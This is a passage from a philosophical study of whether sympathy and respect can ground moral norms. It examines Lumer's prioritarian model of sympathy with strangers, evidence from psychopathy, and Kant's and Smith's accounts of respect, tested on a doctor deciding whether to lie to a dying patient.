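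But attention to one's own acts is not enough to remove the bias. The participants who moved Sheri up the list were also considering their own act, and she was a stranger to them, but they had heard her voice and knew nothing comparable about the other children. Lumer's numerical model avoids this by assuming that we are equally likely to come across any stranger's fate. This may be roughly true over a lifetime, but it wasn't true of the waiting list. To apply his restriction there, participants would have had to think about each child for as long and as vividly as they thought about Sheri, or about none of them in particular.

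Lumer also concedes that different people will rarely value the same object through this kind of sympathy. Vera and Karl can, because they decide together. If Vera owned the works alone, Karl would have no act of his own to consider and could only say what he would feel in her place. That would bring Lumer's repair closer to Hume's, since Karl would have to take up a position that isn't his.

Lumer says the sympathy that remains is only a very weak part of the total. In the example it favours the west stream by 3, while Vera's concern for her brother favours the east stream by 6. Lumer therefore treats it as a signal of what is morally valuable, which stronger motives have to follow. As with Tom's promise, a norm can make up the difference if it carries a penalty worth more than 3 to Vera. She has little reason to welcome such a norm here, but most people in the district have no relatives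 on either stream. If their own interests are not at stake, sympathy with strangers will decide which norm they support. Lumer similarly hopes that a weak feeling everyone shares may decide the outcome when interests conflict.

### People who seem to lack sympathy

Some people appear to have no sympathy, and their conduct may show whether anyone needs it to act morally. Clinicians count a lack of empathy among the signs of psychopathy. According to Denham, psychopaths are usually good at working out what others think and appear to understand their community's moral rules, but the rules don't guide what they do. In laboratory tests, they react unusually weakly to other people's fear and sadness.

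Psychopaths lack more than sympathy, so their disregard for moral norms is weaker evidence that people need sympathy to care about those norms. Prinz points out that psychopaths' emotions are flat in general, and that they feel little fear or sadness on their own account. Denham reports the philosopher Heidi Maibom's suggestion that their lack of fear could explain both why they don't respond to frightened people and why they ignore moral norms. Persson and Savulescu add that psychopaths care little about their own future. Neither concern for a victim nor the prospect of prison is likely to stop them from harming someone.

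A comparison with autistic people helps a little. Many autistic people find it hard to tell what others are thinking but respond to distress much as other people do, and they generally keep norms that protect others. This suggests that feeling matters more for keeping these norms than skill at telling what others are thinking. But the evidence is mixed. Prinz cites a study in which autistic participants scored lower than others on six empathy scales but reported a good deal of personal distress, so perhaps suffering upsets them without their attributing the suffering to the other person.

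Newer findings make it less clear what psychopaths lack. In one study that Denham reports, their bodies reacted to other people's distress as strongly as anyone's. The neuroscientist Jean Decety found differences in brain regions linked with concern, but not in those linked with sharing feelings. Denham sees this as possible evidence against the idea that moral motivation develops out of shared feeling. It doesn't count against sympathy as a moral motive, because sympathy is a form of concern. If Decety is right, psychopaths can share another person's distress but don't care about that person.

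Maibom (2009), in *Feeling for others*, argues more directly that sympathy isn't necessary. She draws on people with frontal lobe damage and argues that someone who can feel neither empathy nor sympathy can still be motivated not to harm others, since he might fear getting hurt himself or be reluctant to add to a cycle of violence. She also doubts that we must sympathise with ourselves to feel obliged not to harm ourselves.

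People without brain damage also often help when they feel little at the time. Denham's example is an overworked nurse who has no sympathy left by the end of her shift but remains committed to her patients. Persson and Savulescu describe someone who pulls a pedestrian out of the path of a bus before he has had time to imagine anything. They suggest that such habits come from earlier occasions when the rescuer did feel for people. A patient whose brain was injured in adulthood may also have habits that come from years of ordinary sympathy before the injury.

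Maibom's argument counts against the view that people can't keep moral norms without sympathy, but Lumer's thesis doesn't require that view. Sympathy can give most people a reason to adopt a norm even if a few patients keep it out of habit or fear. Sympathy can't justify the norm to those patients, who will need some other reason, such as their own safety. If they have none, others can restrain them but can't persuade them, as with Hume's monster.

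### Norms that sympathy does not reach

Besides dietary laws, Denham lists other norms that have little to do with anyone's welfare, including rules about sex and hygiene, and codes of honour. If a code of honour required a disgraced general to kill himself, sympathy would not prompt him to do it, and it would give his friends a reason to stop him.

A defender of sympathy can accept that it doesn't justify codes of honour and say that a norm requiring pointless deaths doesn't deserve a justification. Persson and Savulescu similarly argue that working on Sundays and consensual homosexual acts are not morally wrong, because they neither harm anyone nor leave anyone unjustly worse off. People who care about ritual will object that this excludes what they value. But a believer can have her own reasons for keeping kosher without expecting her neighbours to, and a private code doesn't need Lumer's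 shared standard.

Norms of justice are harder to set aside. Prinz points out, for example, that people condemn tax evasion without picturing any victim. But sympathy can support such norms better than he allows if we apply it to the general practice. One missing payment doesn't noticeably hurt anyone, but when a hospital closes because thousands of people didn't pay, many are hurt. Denham also observes that empathy would probably lead us to favour stealing from the rich to help the poor, and would lead us to oppose punishing offenders. But sympathy with everyone who would live in fear of theft also gives people a reason to want norms of property and punishment.

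The same method doesn't explain everything people mean by fairness. Suppose two sisters do equal work in the family shop, and their father leaves the whole shop to the younger one because she would enjoy it more. The elder sister says she deserves half. She doesn't have to show that she is suffering, and her complaint would be just as good if she soon got over it. Prinz thinks unfairness is wrong because it distributes benefits without regard to desert, however much or little misery it causes. If that is right, sympathy supports the elder sister's claim only as far as such treatment makes people unhappy.

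### How sympathy meets the three conditions

Sympathy meets the motivation condition for most people. Batson's participants offered to take electric shocks for a stranger, and they could feel for her without first accepting a norm. Prinz cites evidence that empathy leads people to help only when helping requires little sacrifice. Persson and Savulescu reply that Prinz can hardly call empathy a weak motive while also complaining that it drives people to favouritism. In any case, a weak motive is enough to meet this condition.

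Whether sympathy meets the stability condition depends on what the sympathetic person values. Someone who learns more about the other children on the waiting list may come to feel for them too, so the information can redirect her sympathy without destroying it. But if she values only her own feelings, she has reason to avoid such information. Lumer's model assumes that prudent people don't try to avoid feeling sympathy. The experiments with Elaine suggest a better basis, the wish that the other person not suffer. Most of the sympathetic students stayed to help when they could have left, and someone with this wish would still have it after learning that she could look away.

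If we include every kind of sympathy, it fails the function condition, because Vera and Karl could never agree. Sympathy with strangers does better. It can support norms against harming people and norms of helping them, including those who have nothing to offer in return, provided that people weigh strangers' suffering in much the same way. It gives less support to norms that protect a person's right to decide for himself. A sympathetic doctor may want to hide a fatal diagnosis from a patient who has asked for the truth, and she may be right that he would be happier not knowing.

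## Getting from sympathy to norms: a worked calculation

Vera and Karl could agree on the west stream because 10 people would get cramps instead of 40. Most choices between norms are harder. A norm might help poor people a little and burden richer people a lot, and we can sympathise with both groups. To choose, we need to know how much sympathy people would feel in each case. Lumer built a model to calculate this for strangers whom we neither like nor dislike and whose conduct we are not judging.

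### From a moment to a whole life

Lumer measures a person's well-being at any moment on a scale from −1, the worst suffering, to 1, the greatest joy, with 0 as neutral. Sympathy can be pity, which is negative, or shared joy, which is positive. To compare their strength, he interviewed people about how long a period of one they would accept in exchange for a period of the other. For instance, someone who would accept a minute of the deepest pity only in return for four minutes of the greatest shared joy feels the pity four times as strongly. Judging by the answers, pity for the worst suffering is 4 to 10 times as strong as shared joy at the greatest happiness. Lumer cautiously used 4, so his scale for sympathy runs from −1 for the deepest pity to 0.25 for the greatest shared joy.

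He also assumes that people hardly react to ordinary well-being, which he puts between 0 and 0.4, and that sympathy levels off near both extremes. For well-being *x*, his formula for sympathy is

S(*x*) = 1.15(*x* + 1)³ − 0.15(*x* + 1)²³ − 1, if *x* is between −1 and 0,

S(*x*) = 0.5*x*⁴ − 0.25*x*⁸, if *x* is between 0 and 1.

| Well-being | −1 | −0.5 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
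| Sympathy | −1 | −0.86 | −0.41 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.25 |

Next, Lumer estimates how much of their lives people spend at each level. He assumes a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the same spread, a standard deviation of 0.16, for everyone. From research on happiness, he puts the long-run average at 0 for the unhappiest people and 0.4 for the happiest. On these assumptions, people with an average of 0 spend half their lives below neutral, those with an average of 0.2 about a tenth, and those with an average of 0.4 less than one per cent.

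The last step is to multiply the sympathy at each level by the share of life spent there, and add up the results. If P(*x*) is the bell curve around a person's average, the expected sympathy is

∫ S(*x*) P(*x*) d*x*, taken from −1 to 1.

The table gives the results for five averages. The last column stretches them to run from 0 to 1.

| Average well-being | Expected sympathy | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
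| 0 | −0.119 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.045 | 0.52 |
| 0.2 | −0.009 | 0.77 |
| 0.3 | 0.008 | 0.89 |
| 0.4 | 0.024 | 1 |

Raising somebody's average from 0 to 0.1 improves expected sympathy by 0.074, but raising it from 0.3 to 0.4 improves it by only 0.016. The first increase has a larger effect because it removes many painful hours for which others would have pitied the person, while someone who averages 0.3 has hardly any painful hours to remove.

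### The curve with *e* = 19

Lumer rescales average well-being too, so that 0 stays 0 and 0.4 becomes 1. He calls the result *u*. He then replaces the calculated values with a simpler curve that lies close to them:

V(*u*) = *e*/(*e* − 1) × (1 − *e*^(−*u*)).

Here *e* is a parameter that Lumer can choose, not Euler's number. A tiny improvement counts *e* times as much at the bottom of the scale as at the top, so a higher *e* gives more weight to improvements for badly off people. If *e* is 1, Lumer sets V(*u*) equal to *u*, so that equal improvements count equally. He finds that an *e* of 19 fits his calculated values best.

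With *e* = 19, raising someone from 0.1 to 0.2 adds about 0.201 to the total value, while raising someone from 0.8 to 0.9 adds about 0.0255. The first improvement therefore counts about 7.9 times as much as the second, although both people gain the same amount of well-being. This ratio is 19 to the power of 0.7, the distance between the two starting points. In *Prioritarismus und Egalitarismus*, Lumer (2025) finds that an improvement from 0 to 0.1 counts 14 times as much as one from 0.9 to 1. He notes that Matthew Adler, who also defends such curves, prefers a different family of them. Lumer rejects that family, partly because its curves can become infinitely steep for the people at the bottom.

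### Priority for the worse off

A utilitarian adds up everyone's well-being and prefers the outcome with the highest total. A prioritarian first converts each person's well-being with a curve that always rises but keeps getting flatter, and then adds up the converted amounts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) gives a test that separates the two. A better-off person loses some well-being and a worse-off person gains the same amount, but the first doesn't end up worse off than the second. The prioritarian thinks the outcome is better, while the utilitarian is indifferent because the total is the same. Lumer's curve keeps getting flatter, so his theory is prioritarian.

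This doesn't mean that the option that is better for the worse off is always better overall. In an example of Thomas Nagel's, a family can move to the city, where their sick child can get treatment, or to a suburb that would be better for their healthy child. Derek Parfit, whose 1991 lecture made prioritarianism prominent, gave the healthy child 20 in the city and 25 in the suburb, and the sick child 10 and 9. A utilitarian prefers the suburb because its total is 34 and the city's is 30. Nagel was inclined to choose the city, and a prioritarian can agree with him if her curve bends enough. Lumer's curve doesn't bend quite enough. If 25 stands for the top of his scale, the suburb scores 1.690 and the city 1.686, and the suburb also scores higher if 25 stands for any lower point.

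Prioritarians also differ from egalitarians, who object to inequality itself. Lumer compares a society in which three people have 0.75, 0.75 and 0 with one that has the same total but in which they have 1, 0.25 and 0.25. He thinks a true egalitarian must rank the two equally, because the departures from the average are the same size in both, but in opposite directions. On his curve the second society is better, by 2.10 to 1.88, since nobody in it is at the bottom. He put a choice of this kind to 79 people, and 64 made the prioritarian choice, while only one found the options equally good. He can't use these answers to justify his theory, because he rejects intuitions as a basis for norms. But they do show that most people would not find the standard he derives from sympathy strange.

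### From values to norms

So far the calculation only ranks outcomes. Lumer justifies norms as means to valuable outcomes, so we can also use the calculation to compare norms.

Suppose a district is choosing a norm for a dye works on a stream, and the number of people who depend on the works for their living equals the number who live along the stream. The table gives invented levels of well-being for a typical person in each group.

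| Norm | Along the stream | At the works | Sum of well-being | Sum on Lumer's curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The works may discharge its waste freely | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.43 |
| The works must treat its waste | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.49 |
| The works must close | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.20 |

A utilitarian would let the works discharge freely, but treatment ranks first on Lumer's curve. Closure ranks last on both measures, though it does most for the people along the stream. Because a norm achieves nothing if nobody follows it, a real comparison would also have to include the cost of inspections and the harm done by owners who ignore the rule.

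This argument doesn't assume that pollution is wrong, so it gives anyone who feels some sympathy for strangers a reason to support treatment, even if they doubt that pollution is wrong. But the reason is weak, especially for an owner who would have to pay for the equipment, so social norms and people's sense of their own moral worth have to strengthen it. The owner may fear his neighbours and the inspectors, and he may want to think of himself as someone who follows the rule.

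Moral self-worth depends on moral judgement, so Lumer excludes it as a ground for norms. Here it only helps people keep a norm that they already have another reason to adopt. He doesn't expect the extra motives to be there from the start, and requires only that sympathy, perhaps together with other motives, be strong enough to establish moral norms in the long run of history. In the district, people with nothing to lose might introduce the rule first, and the owners' children might grow up to be proud of keeping it.

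But these motives would support a useless norm just as well. If chemists found that treated waste was as harmful as untreated waste, sympathy would no longer give anyone a reason to require treatment. Inspectors might still fine the owners for years, though, and some owners might still be proud of their equipment. People who want their norms to rest on sympathy therefore have to keep checking what the norms achieve.

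### How much depends on the measurements

Lumer calls his measurements provisional. He expects better ones to change the exact curve but not its prioritarian shape, which he thinks depends only on pity being stronger than shared joy. We can check this by keeping his ratio of 4 and dropping his other assumptions about the shape of sympathy. If sympathy rises in a straight line from −1 to 0 and then in a flatter one from 0 to 0.25, the worse off still get priority, but a tiny improvement at the bottom now counts only about 2.5 times as much as one at the top. Even with a ratio of 10, it counts only about 5 times as much.

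So the direction of Lumer's result holds up, but most of the factor of 19 comes from his assumption that people hardly react to ordinary well-being. His formula makes pity at −0.5 about 28 times as strong as shared joy at 0.5, whereas the ratio he reports from the interviews concerns only the extremes. This matters for norms because, with the straight lines, free discharge does better than treatment at a ratio of 4 but worse at a ratio of 10.

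Replacing the calculated values with a smooth curve gives even more priority to the worse off. In the calculation, raising the lowest average by 0.1 produces roughly five times as much sympathy as raising 0.3 to 0.4, while on the smooth curve it counts nine times as much. The curve and the calculated values differ most at the highest levels of well-being, where the calculated values begin to climb faster again. Lumer suggests that this is because we take special delight in somebody who is nearly perfectly well off. He considers the effect small and prefers a curve that flattens throughout, but his reasons concern what a moral value function should look like and are not evidence of how people feel.

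He also can't rely on the principle that bad is generally stronger than good. Psychologists widely accept this principle, but Corns (2018) argues in *Rethinking the Negativity Bias* that they should reject it. Pity may still be stronger than shared joy, but the evidence for that has to come from studies of pity and joy.

### Whose feelings count

The range from 4 to 10 in Lumer's own interviews casts doubt on the subject universality of sympathy with strangers. Suppose two neighbours can each either spare one stranger an hour of the worst suffering or give six others an hour of the greatest joy. If the first neighbour's pity is 4 times as strong as her joy, the six hours of joy are worth 1.5 hours of suffering to her, and she chooses the joy. If the second's is 10 times as strong, they are worth only 0.6 hours to him, and he prevents the suffering. If the range reflects differences between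 people, sympathy with strangers doesn't provide a fully shared standard, even without partiality for friends and relatives. Both neighbours would still help the sufferer if the choice were between one person's pain and one person's joy, and that may be enough agreement for many norms.

Because the model is hedonistic and counts only the sympathiser's own feelings, expected sympathy is negative for anyone whose average is below about 0.25, including people who are moderately happy. A man with an average of 0.2 enjoys his life on the whole, yet strangers would on balance feel better if they never heard of him. Rescaling hides this by adding the same amount for every person. This makes no difference if the same people exist whatever we choose, but it matters for a norm about having children, because on the original scale every moderately happy child makes things worse.

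A related difficulty is that people sympathize with how someone is doing at a particular moment, while Lumer's curve uses only the person's average well-being over a lifetime. People would feel hardly any pity for someone whose well-being was always 0.2. Someone with the same average and Lumer's standard spread has many bad hours, so the expected sympathy with him is negative. A norm that made everyone's worst hours milder but took away some pleasant ones could leave everyone's average unchanged. People would then feel less pity, but the norm would have no value on Lumer's curve.

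If we start instead from people's wish that a stranger not suffer, we have to measure how strong that wish is, and the result might be quite different. People who hardly notice a stranger's ordinary comfort may still want him to have it and be willing to pay something towards it.

### Strength of feeling and moral importance

Philosophers disagree about whether suffering makes a stronger claim on us than happiness. *Does disease incite a stronger moral appeal than health?* lists classical utilitarianism among the views that weigh the two equally, and negative utilitarianism among those that give suffering more weight. Lumer's model would make this a question of measurement.

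It isn't clear what he has measured, though. Perhaps people pity the worst suffering so strongly because it is much further from neutral than the greatest joy. In that case he should have put it at −4 instead of −1, and a utilitarian using the corrected scale would also give it four times the weight. The Center for Reducing Suffering, which campaigns for giving priority to suffering, doubts in its *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* that a single scale can measure both intensities. Greaves (2015), in *Antiprioritarianism*, raises the more general problem that the prioritarian's claim is hard to state precisely. Before we can say that a gain matters more morally when it goes to someone worse off, we need a way of telling that two gains are the same size.

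Another worry is that we may overlook what matters. Most of life falls between 0 and 0.4, where Lumer's sympathisers feel almost nothing. A clerk whose job becomes slightly less dull every day for forty years gets a real benefit, even if nobody could feel much joy about it.

Lumer can answer that sympathy can't mismeasure moral value, since he equates the two. But then moral value changes whenever sympathy does. If people learned to take twice as much joy in strangers' happiness, improvements for the poor would count for less compared with improvements for the rich, although nothing had changed for the poor. People who want a standard for settling disputes may accept this, since they would all have changed together. It is harder to explain to the people along the stream, who could lose their clean water because the rest of the district had learned to share more of the owners' joy.

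## Testing respect

The people along the stream might object that their clean water shouldn't depend on how much joy others take in the owners' lives. They want a limit on what the rest of the district may do to them, whatever anyone feels. To respect a person or a law is to treat them as setting such limits, so respect might ground norms that sympathy can't.

A lie for someone's own good is a useful test because sympathy and respect can favour different answers. Walter has cancer but feels well and is planning a trip for next spring. He asks his doctor, Judith, whether the treatment is working. It isn't, and he will probably die before the winter is over. Judith thinks he would be happier not knowing, so sympathy inclines her to say that it is working. Respect favours telling him the truth, because it is his life and he has asked.

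### Three kinds of respect

Judith may respect Walter because he nursed his wife through a long illness. She may respect him as a person, whatever he has done. Or she may respect a moral law that forbids lying, and tell Walter the truth because the law applies to him as it does to everyone.

*Achtung in Kant and Smith* (Walschots, 2022) uses Stephen Darwall's 1977 distinction between appraisal respect and recognition respect. Appraisal respect is a favourable opinion of someone, either as a person or in some pursuit. It comes in degrees, and people have to earn it. Recognition respect means giving a fact its proper weight when deciding what to do. Judith might have little appraisal respect for Walter because she finds him vain and lazy, but still give full weight to the fact that he is a person and has asked her a question.

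Appraisal respect can't ground a norm of honesty towards patients, because it would protect only the admirable ones. It might not protect even them. If Judith admires Walter for all he did for his wife, she may hide the truth from him because she thinks he has earned a few peaceful months.

Kant's word for respect is *Achtung*. According to Walschots, Kant applies it to the moral law, to people who set an example of obeying the law, and to people simply as persons. Kant says that his spirit bows before a humble man more upright than himself, whether he wants it to or not. This response is close to appraisal respect, but Kant says that respect for a person is really only respect for the law.

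### How respect for the law works in Kant

In lectures from the 1770s, Kant said that nobody could see how a judgement of the understanding gets the power to move us, and he called the answer the philosopher's stone. At that time he relied on education and religion to train people to feel ashamed of bad acts until they loathed what they judged to be wrong. Walschots objects that this leaves little role for the judgement, since someone with well-trained feelings could act well without it. From 1784, Kant held that awareness of the moral law itself produces a feeling of respect, which moves people to obey the law.

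Goy's *Immanuel Kant on the Moral Feeling of Respect* describes how this happens. Suppose Tom has promised to drive Ruth to hospital but is about to ring her with an excuse so that he can go to the match.

1. Tom becomes aware of a law that he has to obey whatever he would like to do.
2. This awareness checks his self-love. He can't go on treating his wish to see the match as decisive, and he finds this painful and humbling.
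3. He also feels a kind of self-esteem, because he sees that he can rise above his wishes.
4. The feeling moves him to keep his promise.

Tom feels the pain only because he has wishes that the law can thwart. Kant therefore thinks that a supreme being, who has no such wishes, couldn't feel respect for the law.

Kant admits that he can't explain how a law moves the will, and claims only to describe what happens in us when it does. Goy thinks the feeling of respect causes the act, while other commentators think it only accompanies the act. *Kant on Moral Respect* rejects both views and argues that respect is identical with the law's determining the will.

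This dispute matters little for grounding norms, because on all these readings respect involves awareness of a law that binds us. Kant says that respect for the law is identical with consciousness of one's duty. Goy adds that Kant thinks even children and uneducated people can feel the worth of a dutiful act without forming a moral judgement. But on her reading, the feeling has the same content as the judgement would. Tom can't feel it while he doubts that he has any duty to keep promises. So in Lumer's scheme, respect for the law belongs with the motives that come from moral judgement, not with sympathy.

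### The philanthropist who has lost his sympathy

Kant's best-known example of acting from duty is a man who used to enjoy helping people but has lost his sympathy for them through grief. He can still help, but he is too occupied with his own needs to be moved by theirs. If he tears himself out of this "deadly insensibility" and helps from duty alone, Kant says, his action has genuine moral worth for the first time.

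Kant's contemporary Friedrich Schiller mocked this view in verse. In his poem, a man who worries that he enjoys helping his friends is told to despise them first and then do his duty with aversion. *Kant on Sympathy and Moral Motives* (Borges, 2002) sets out readings of the example that avoid this result.

Richard Henson distinguishes two things that "moral worth" could mean. It could be like a medal for winning a battle, which the philanthropist deserves only if he acted from duty without any other motive to help. Or it could be like a good report on a soldier's fitness, which he deserves if his sense of duty would have made him help on its own, even if he also felt like helping.

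Barbara Herman sees a problem with the idea that the sense of duty must be sufficient. A shopkeeper's sense of duty may be enough to keep him honest today, when honesty is also profitable, but give way tomorrow, when cheating pays better. If we require a sense of duty that would defeat any temptation, we are again treating moral worth as a medal. Yet cheating tomorrow wouldn't take away the worth of his honesty today. In her view, that worth depends on whether he treats his inclination as his reason for acting, and he can have the inclination without doing so. Borges says most commentators now accept that sympathy doesn't reduce an act's moral worth if it isn't what motivates the person.

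In the later *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant says we have a conditional duty to use our natural sympathy as a means to active benevolence. Borges takes this to mean that sympathy may motivate us to act when respect for the law isn't enough.

If people like the grieving philanthropist exist, they show that someone can keep following a norm of helping after he loses his sympathy. This reliability is valuable, since a patient would rather not depend on his doctor's mood. But the philanthropist accepted the norm before his grief and still accepts it. If grief also led him to ask why anyone should help strangers, he would be doubting the duty he respects. Respect for the moral law could then give him a reason only if, as Kantians argue, nobody who acts for reasons can really doubt that law.

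### Smith's regard for general rules

Adam Smith also gave respect a central place, though like Hume he started from sympathy. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) he says that we judge other people's feelings by imagining ourselves in their situation, and approve if we would feel the same. To judge ourselves, we imagine how an impartial spectator would feel about us. But just before we act, we are often in too much of a hurry to do this, or we deceive ourselves. So we form general rules by noticing what people usually approve and condemn, and we come to hold these rules in awe.

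Smith describes a furious man who thinks the death of his enemy would be small compensation for a slight provocation. But he has seen how horrible such revenge looks when others take it, and has made it a rule never to take it himself. His reverence for the rule holds him back. Even if he breaks it, he can't entirely lose his respect for it.

Mordacci (2023), in *From Sympathy to Respect*, finds that Smith and Kant both treat respect as a special feeling and as the proper source of moral motivation. Mordacci concludes that Smith's sentimentalism, which bases morality on feeling, may be compatible with Kant's rationalism, at least about motivation. Walschots offers a historical explanation for the similarity. The German translation of Smith's book that Kant read mostly uses *Achtung* for Smith's "regard" for rules, and Walschots thinks Kant likely took the core of his idea of respect from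 there.

They still disagree about how often respect should be the motive. On Walschots's reading, Smith wants the sense of duty to govern all our conduct but doesn't want it to be our only motive. When we are kind to a friend, we should act at least as much from kindness as from any rule. Duty should be the main motive where the natural motive is ugly or petty, as when we punish someone or save small sums. He also thinks that only the rules of justice are exact enough to follow strictly, whereas the rules of gratitude and friendship have too many exceptions.

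The more important difference for grounding norms is where the rules get their authority. Kant's law binds every rational being, whatever that being wants, whereas Smith's general rules, as Walschots explains them, bind people who want the approval of others and want to be virtuous. If the furious man asked what was wrong with revenge, Smith could describe how it looks to someone who feels for the victim. Respect for the rule helps the man keep it when he is angry, but the rule itself comes from the feelings of spectators. Schopenhauer similarly describes principles as a reservoir that stores what compassion supplies.

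Some of Smith's followers give the impartial spectator more authority. Ben-Moshe (2023), in *An Adam Smithian Account of Humanity*, argues that the spectator's standpoint determines the weight of at least some of our reasons, and that these reasons constrain the ones we have from our own point of view. If an impartial spectator cared more about Walter's question than about Judith's wish to avoid a painful conversation, her wish would then have to give way. But a doctor who sees no reason to be honest may also ask why she should take up the spectator's standpoint.

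### Respecting someone without judging that he has rights

Respect for persons is a better ground for moral norms than respect for the law only if people can feel it before they accept the norm it supports. *Compassion and Sympathy as Moral Motivation* (Sverdlik 1999) distinguishes two senses of "moral emotion" that help test this. A moral emotion in the strict sense includes a belief that uses a moral term, as guilt includes the belief that one has done wrong. A moral emotion in the loose sense needs only a more general belief about good or harm, as sympathy includes the belief that someone is badly off.

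Judith's respect is a moral emotion in the strict sense if it includes the belief that Walter has a right to the truth. Darwall's early account of moral recognition respect suggests that it does. On that account, to respect something is to see it as restricting which acts are morally acceptable, so Judith couldn't respect Walter in this sense without first making a moral judgement.

Darwall later described respect as a response to another person's authority to make claims on us. Rozeboom (2017), in *The Motives for Moral Credit*, summarises this view and contrasts respect with care. Caring about a person involves imagining what life is like for him and wanting him to do well. Someone who respects him accepts norms that call for heeding his authority, so she pays attention to his decisions and demands. She feels guilty if she ignores them and indignant if others do.

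Rozeboom imagines a neighbour who leaves early for work and asks him not to make noise after ten. If he cared about the neighbour, he might keep quiet without being asked, but he might also turn up the music if he discovered that the man could sleep through anything. If he respected the neighbour, he would keep quiet because the neighbour had asked him to.

Rozeboom holds that people can do an act from the right motives without thinking it right. Huckleberry Finn seems to act from sympathy when he helps Jim escape from slavery, although he believes that he is doing wrong. Rozeboom suggests that respect, too, can move someone who hasn't judged that the act is right. He may be correct, but moving someone in this way isn't enough for respect to ground a norm. If respecting Walter consists in accepting a norm that doctors must answer their patients truthfully, then Judith's respect gives her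 no reason to adopt that norm, because she would already have adopted it.

So respect can ground norms only if people can have some simpler form of it. Consider a woman who finds a friend's diary open on the kitchen table and looks away. She may notice only that these are his thoughts and that he hasn't shown them to her, without thinking about his right to privacy. If she later decided there was nothing wrong with reading other people's diaries, but still didn't want to read his, her respect wouldn't depend on a moral judgement.

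Her reluctance could also be a habit from childhood, like the guilt of the woman who had to hand in every coin she found. We could test this by seeing how she reacts to something nobody taught her about, such as a recording of her friend talking to himself. If she turns it off, she is probably responding to him and not just repeating a lesson. The psychologist Jean Piaget thought that children respect particular people before they respect rules, which would also fit the idea of a simpler respect.

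The respectful wallet finder, whose motive was hard to classify, may have this attitude too. Lumer rightly puts such respect among the motives close to morality. Examples like the diary can't show how many people have it, or how strongly, so that has to be studied empirically.

### Lumer's verdict

Lumer thinks that nearly everyone shares feelings of respect as well as compassion, but in the volume edited by Schefczyk and Schmidt-Petri he bases moral value on compassion alone. He argues that we can hardly aim for the best possible balance of feelings of respect, because respect is rather passive and moves us only to defend what we respect.

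Judith's respect for Walter would make her protest if his relatives hid his letters from him, but it wouldn't make her raise money for a hospice. Sympathy might move her to do that, and it also gives her some idea of how much good a hospice would do compared with a new ambulance.

This is a good reason not to build a scale of value on respect. To choose a norm for the dye works, the district had to compare many gains and losses of different sizes, and respect offers no obvious way to do that. But a norm against lying to patients needs no such scale. Respect makes people refuse to do certain things to others, so it seems well suited to norms that forbid those things.

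The passivity that Lumer notices may even be an advantage here. Suppose two other doctors will lie to their patients unless Judith lies to Walter. If she only wanted there to be as few lies as possible, she would lie to him. But as Rozeboom points out, we can value a person without treating him as something we want to possess or bring about. If Judith respects Walter in this way, she won't lie to him to keep the other two doctors honest.

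Respect may also be less passive than Lumer claims. Sverdlik lists respect among the ordinary motives of teachers, along with the desire to inform students and deepen their understanding. A doctor might hire an interpreter so that a foreign patient can make his own decision. Lumer could reply that the doctor goes to this trouble because she also wants to help the patient. But her respect would still explain why she hires an interpreter instead of deciding for him.

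Lumer's claim that nearly everyone shares feelings of respect has less support than his claims about sympathy. He interviewed people about the strength of pity and shared joy, but his essay reports no such measurements for respect.

### Telling Walter the truth

We can see how far sympathy and respect diverge by changing the facts about Walter.

| Situation | Judith's sympathy favours | Judith's respect for Walter favours |
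|---|---|---|
| He asks, and the truth would make him miserable | Lying | Telling him |
| He asks, and would never discover a lie | Lying, with less hesitation | Telling him |
| He asks her not to tell him, though the news would lead him to make peace with his brother | Telling him | Saying nothing |
| He is delirious and asks when his dead wife is coming | Saying she is on her way | Hard to say |
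| He has a different, curable illness, but will refuse the cure unless she lies about it | Lying | Telling him |

Respect isn't always a reason to tell the truth. When Walter asks not to know, it is a reason to stay silent, while a sympathetic doctor wants to tell him. When he is delirious, he may be unable to decide anything, so it is unclear what heeding him would mean. In the last case, many people would lie, including some who respect Walter. A norm based on both motives could allow an exception when a life is at stake.

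A defender of sympathy can reply that Judith should think about the whole practice, as with taxes and theft. Suppose 100 patients ask whether their treatment is working, and for 10 of them it isn't. A comforting lie is worth 5 to each of those 10. But if patients know that doctors tell such lies, the other 90 can't trust good news, so each of them loses 1. Even if the dying patients still believe what they hear, the patients together gain 50 and lose 90. Someone who felt for all 100 would want doctors to be honest.

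This argument works only when the numbers are favourable. If treatment fails for 30 of the 100, lying gains 150 and loses 70. If the doctors keep the practice secret, the healthy patients lose nothing, and lying gains more than it loses in either case. Sympathy then gives the doctors a reason to hide what they do, whereas respect gives them a reason to be honest with patients who want the truth, whatever the numbers are.

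A richer kind of sympathy might lead a doctor to care about Walter's wish to know as well as his mood. But she would have to weigh that wish against the months of contentment a lie would give him, and he won't suffer from a deception he doesn't know about. If she refuses to weigh the two because the question is Walter's to settle, she is acting from respect.

Respect also does well on the stability condition. If research showed that patients with false hopes live more happily and never regret it, Judith's sympathy would incline her even more towards lying. Her respect wouldn't change, because she never based it on a forecast of Walter's happiness.

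Whether respect meets the motivation condition depends on whom one is talking to. A doctor who sees nothing wrong with kind lies may change her mind when she hears that Walter has to decide whether to sell his house. Sympathy could explain this, since he might make a costly mistake. A better test is a patient who has nothing to decide and only wants to know. A doctor with the diary reader's attitude would still feel some reluctance to deceive him. If another doctor feels none, respect doesn't justify the norm to her, though she may have other reasons to accept it, such as wanting her own doctor to be honest.

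### Where a person's authority ends

Respect doesn't determine who has authority over which matters. A neighbour may ask for quiet after ten at night, but he can't demand silence all day. Walter's daughter may think that a family should decide what an ill father is told, while Judith thinks that he should decide. Both respect him, but they disagree about how far his authority extends, so their respect lacks the subject universality that Lumer wants from a shared standard. If a norm has to settle who decides, respect can't be its only ground.

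Other motives can help to draw the line. Nearly everyone benefits from quiet at night but would be worse off if people also had to be silent during the day, so the interest in cooperation supports a rule that requires quiet from about ten at night. Respect for the neighbour then gives people a reason not to make an exception whenever a party would please more people than it would disturb. Similarly, sympathy and people's interest in making their own plans could support letting each patient decide what doctors tell him about his illness. Respect could then support a norm that doctors follow his choice even when they expect a lie to make him happier.

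Babies and animals make no decisions that anyone could defer to in this way, so respect for another's authority gives little support to norms of looking after them. Rozeboom suggests that a caring attitude toward animals draws on sympathetic concern, which comes from imagining what an animal's troubles are like for it.

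## Testing motives that come from moral judgement

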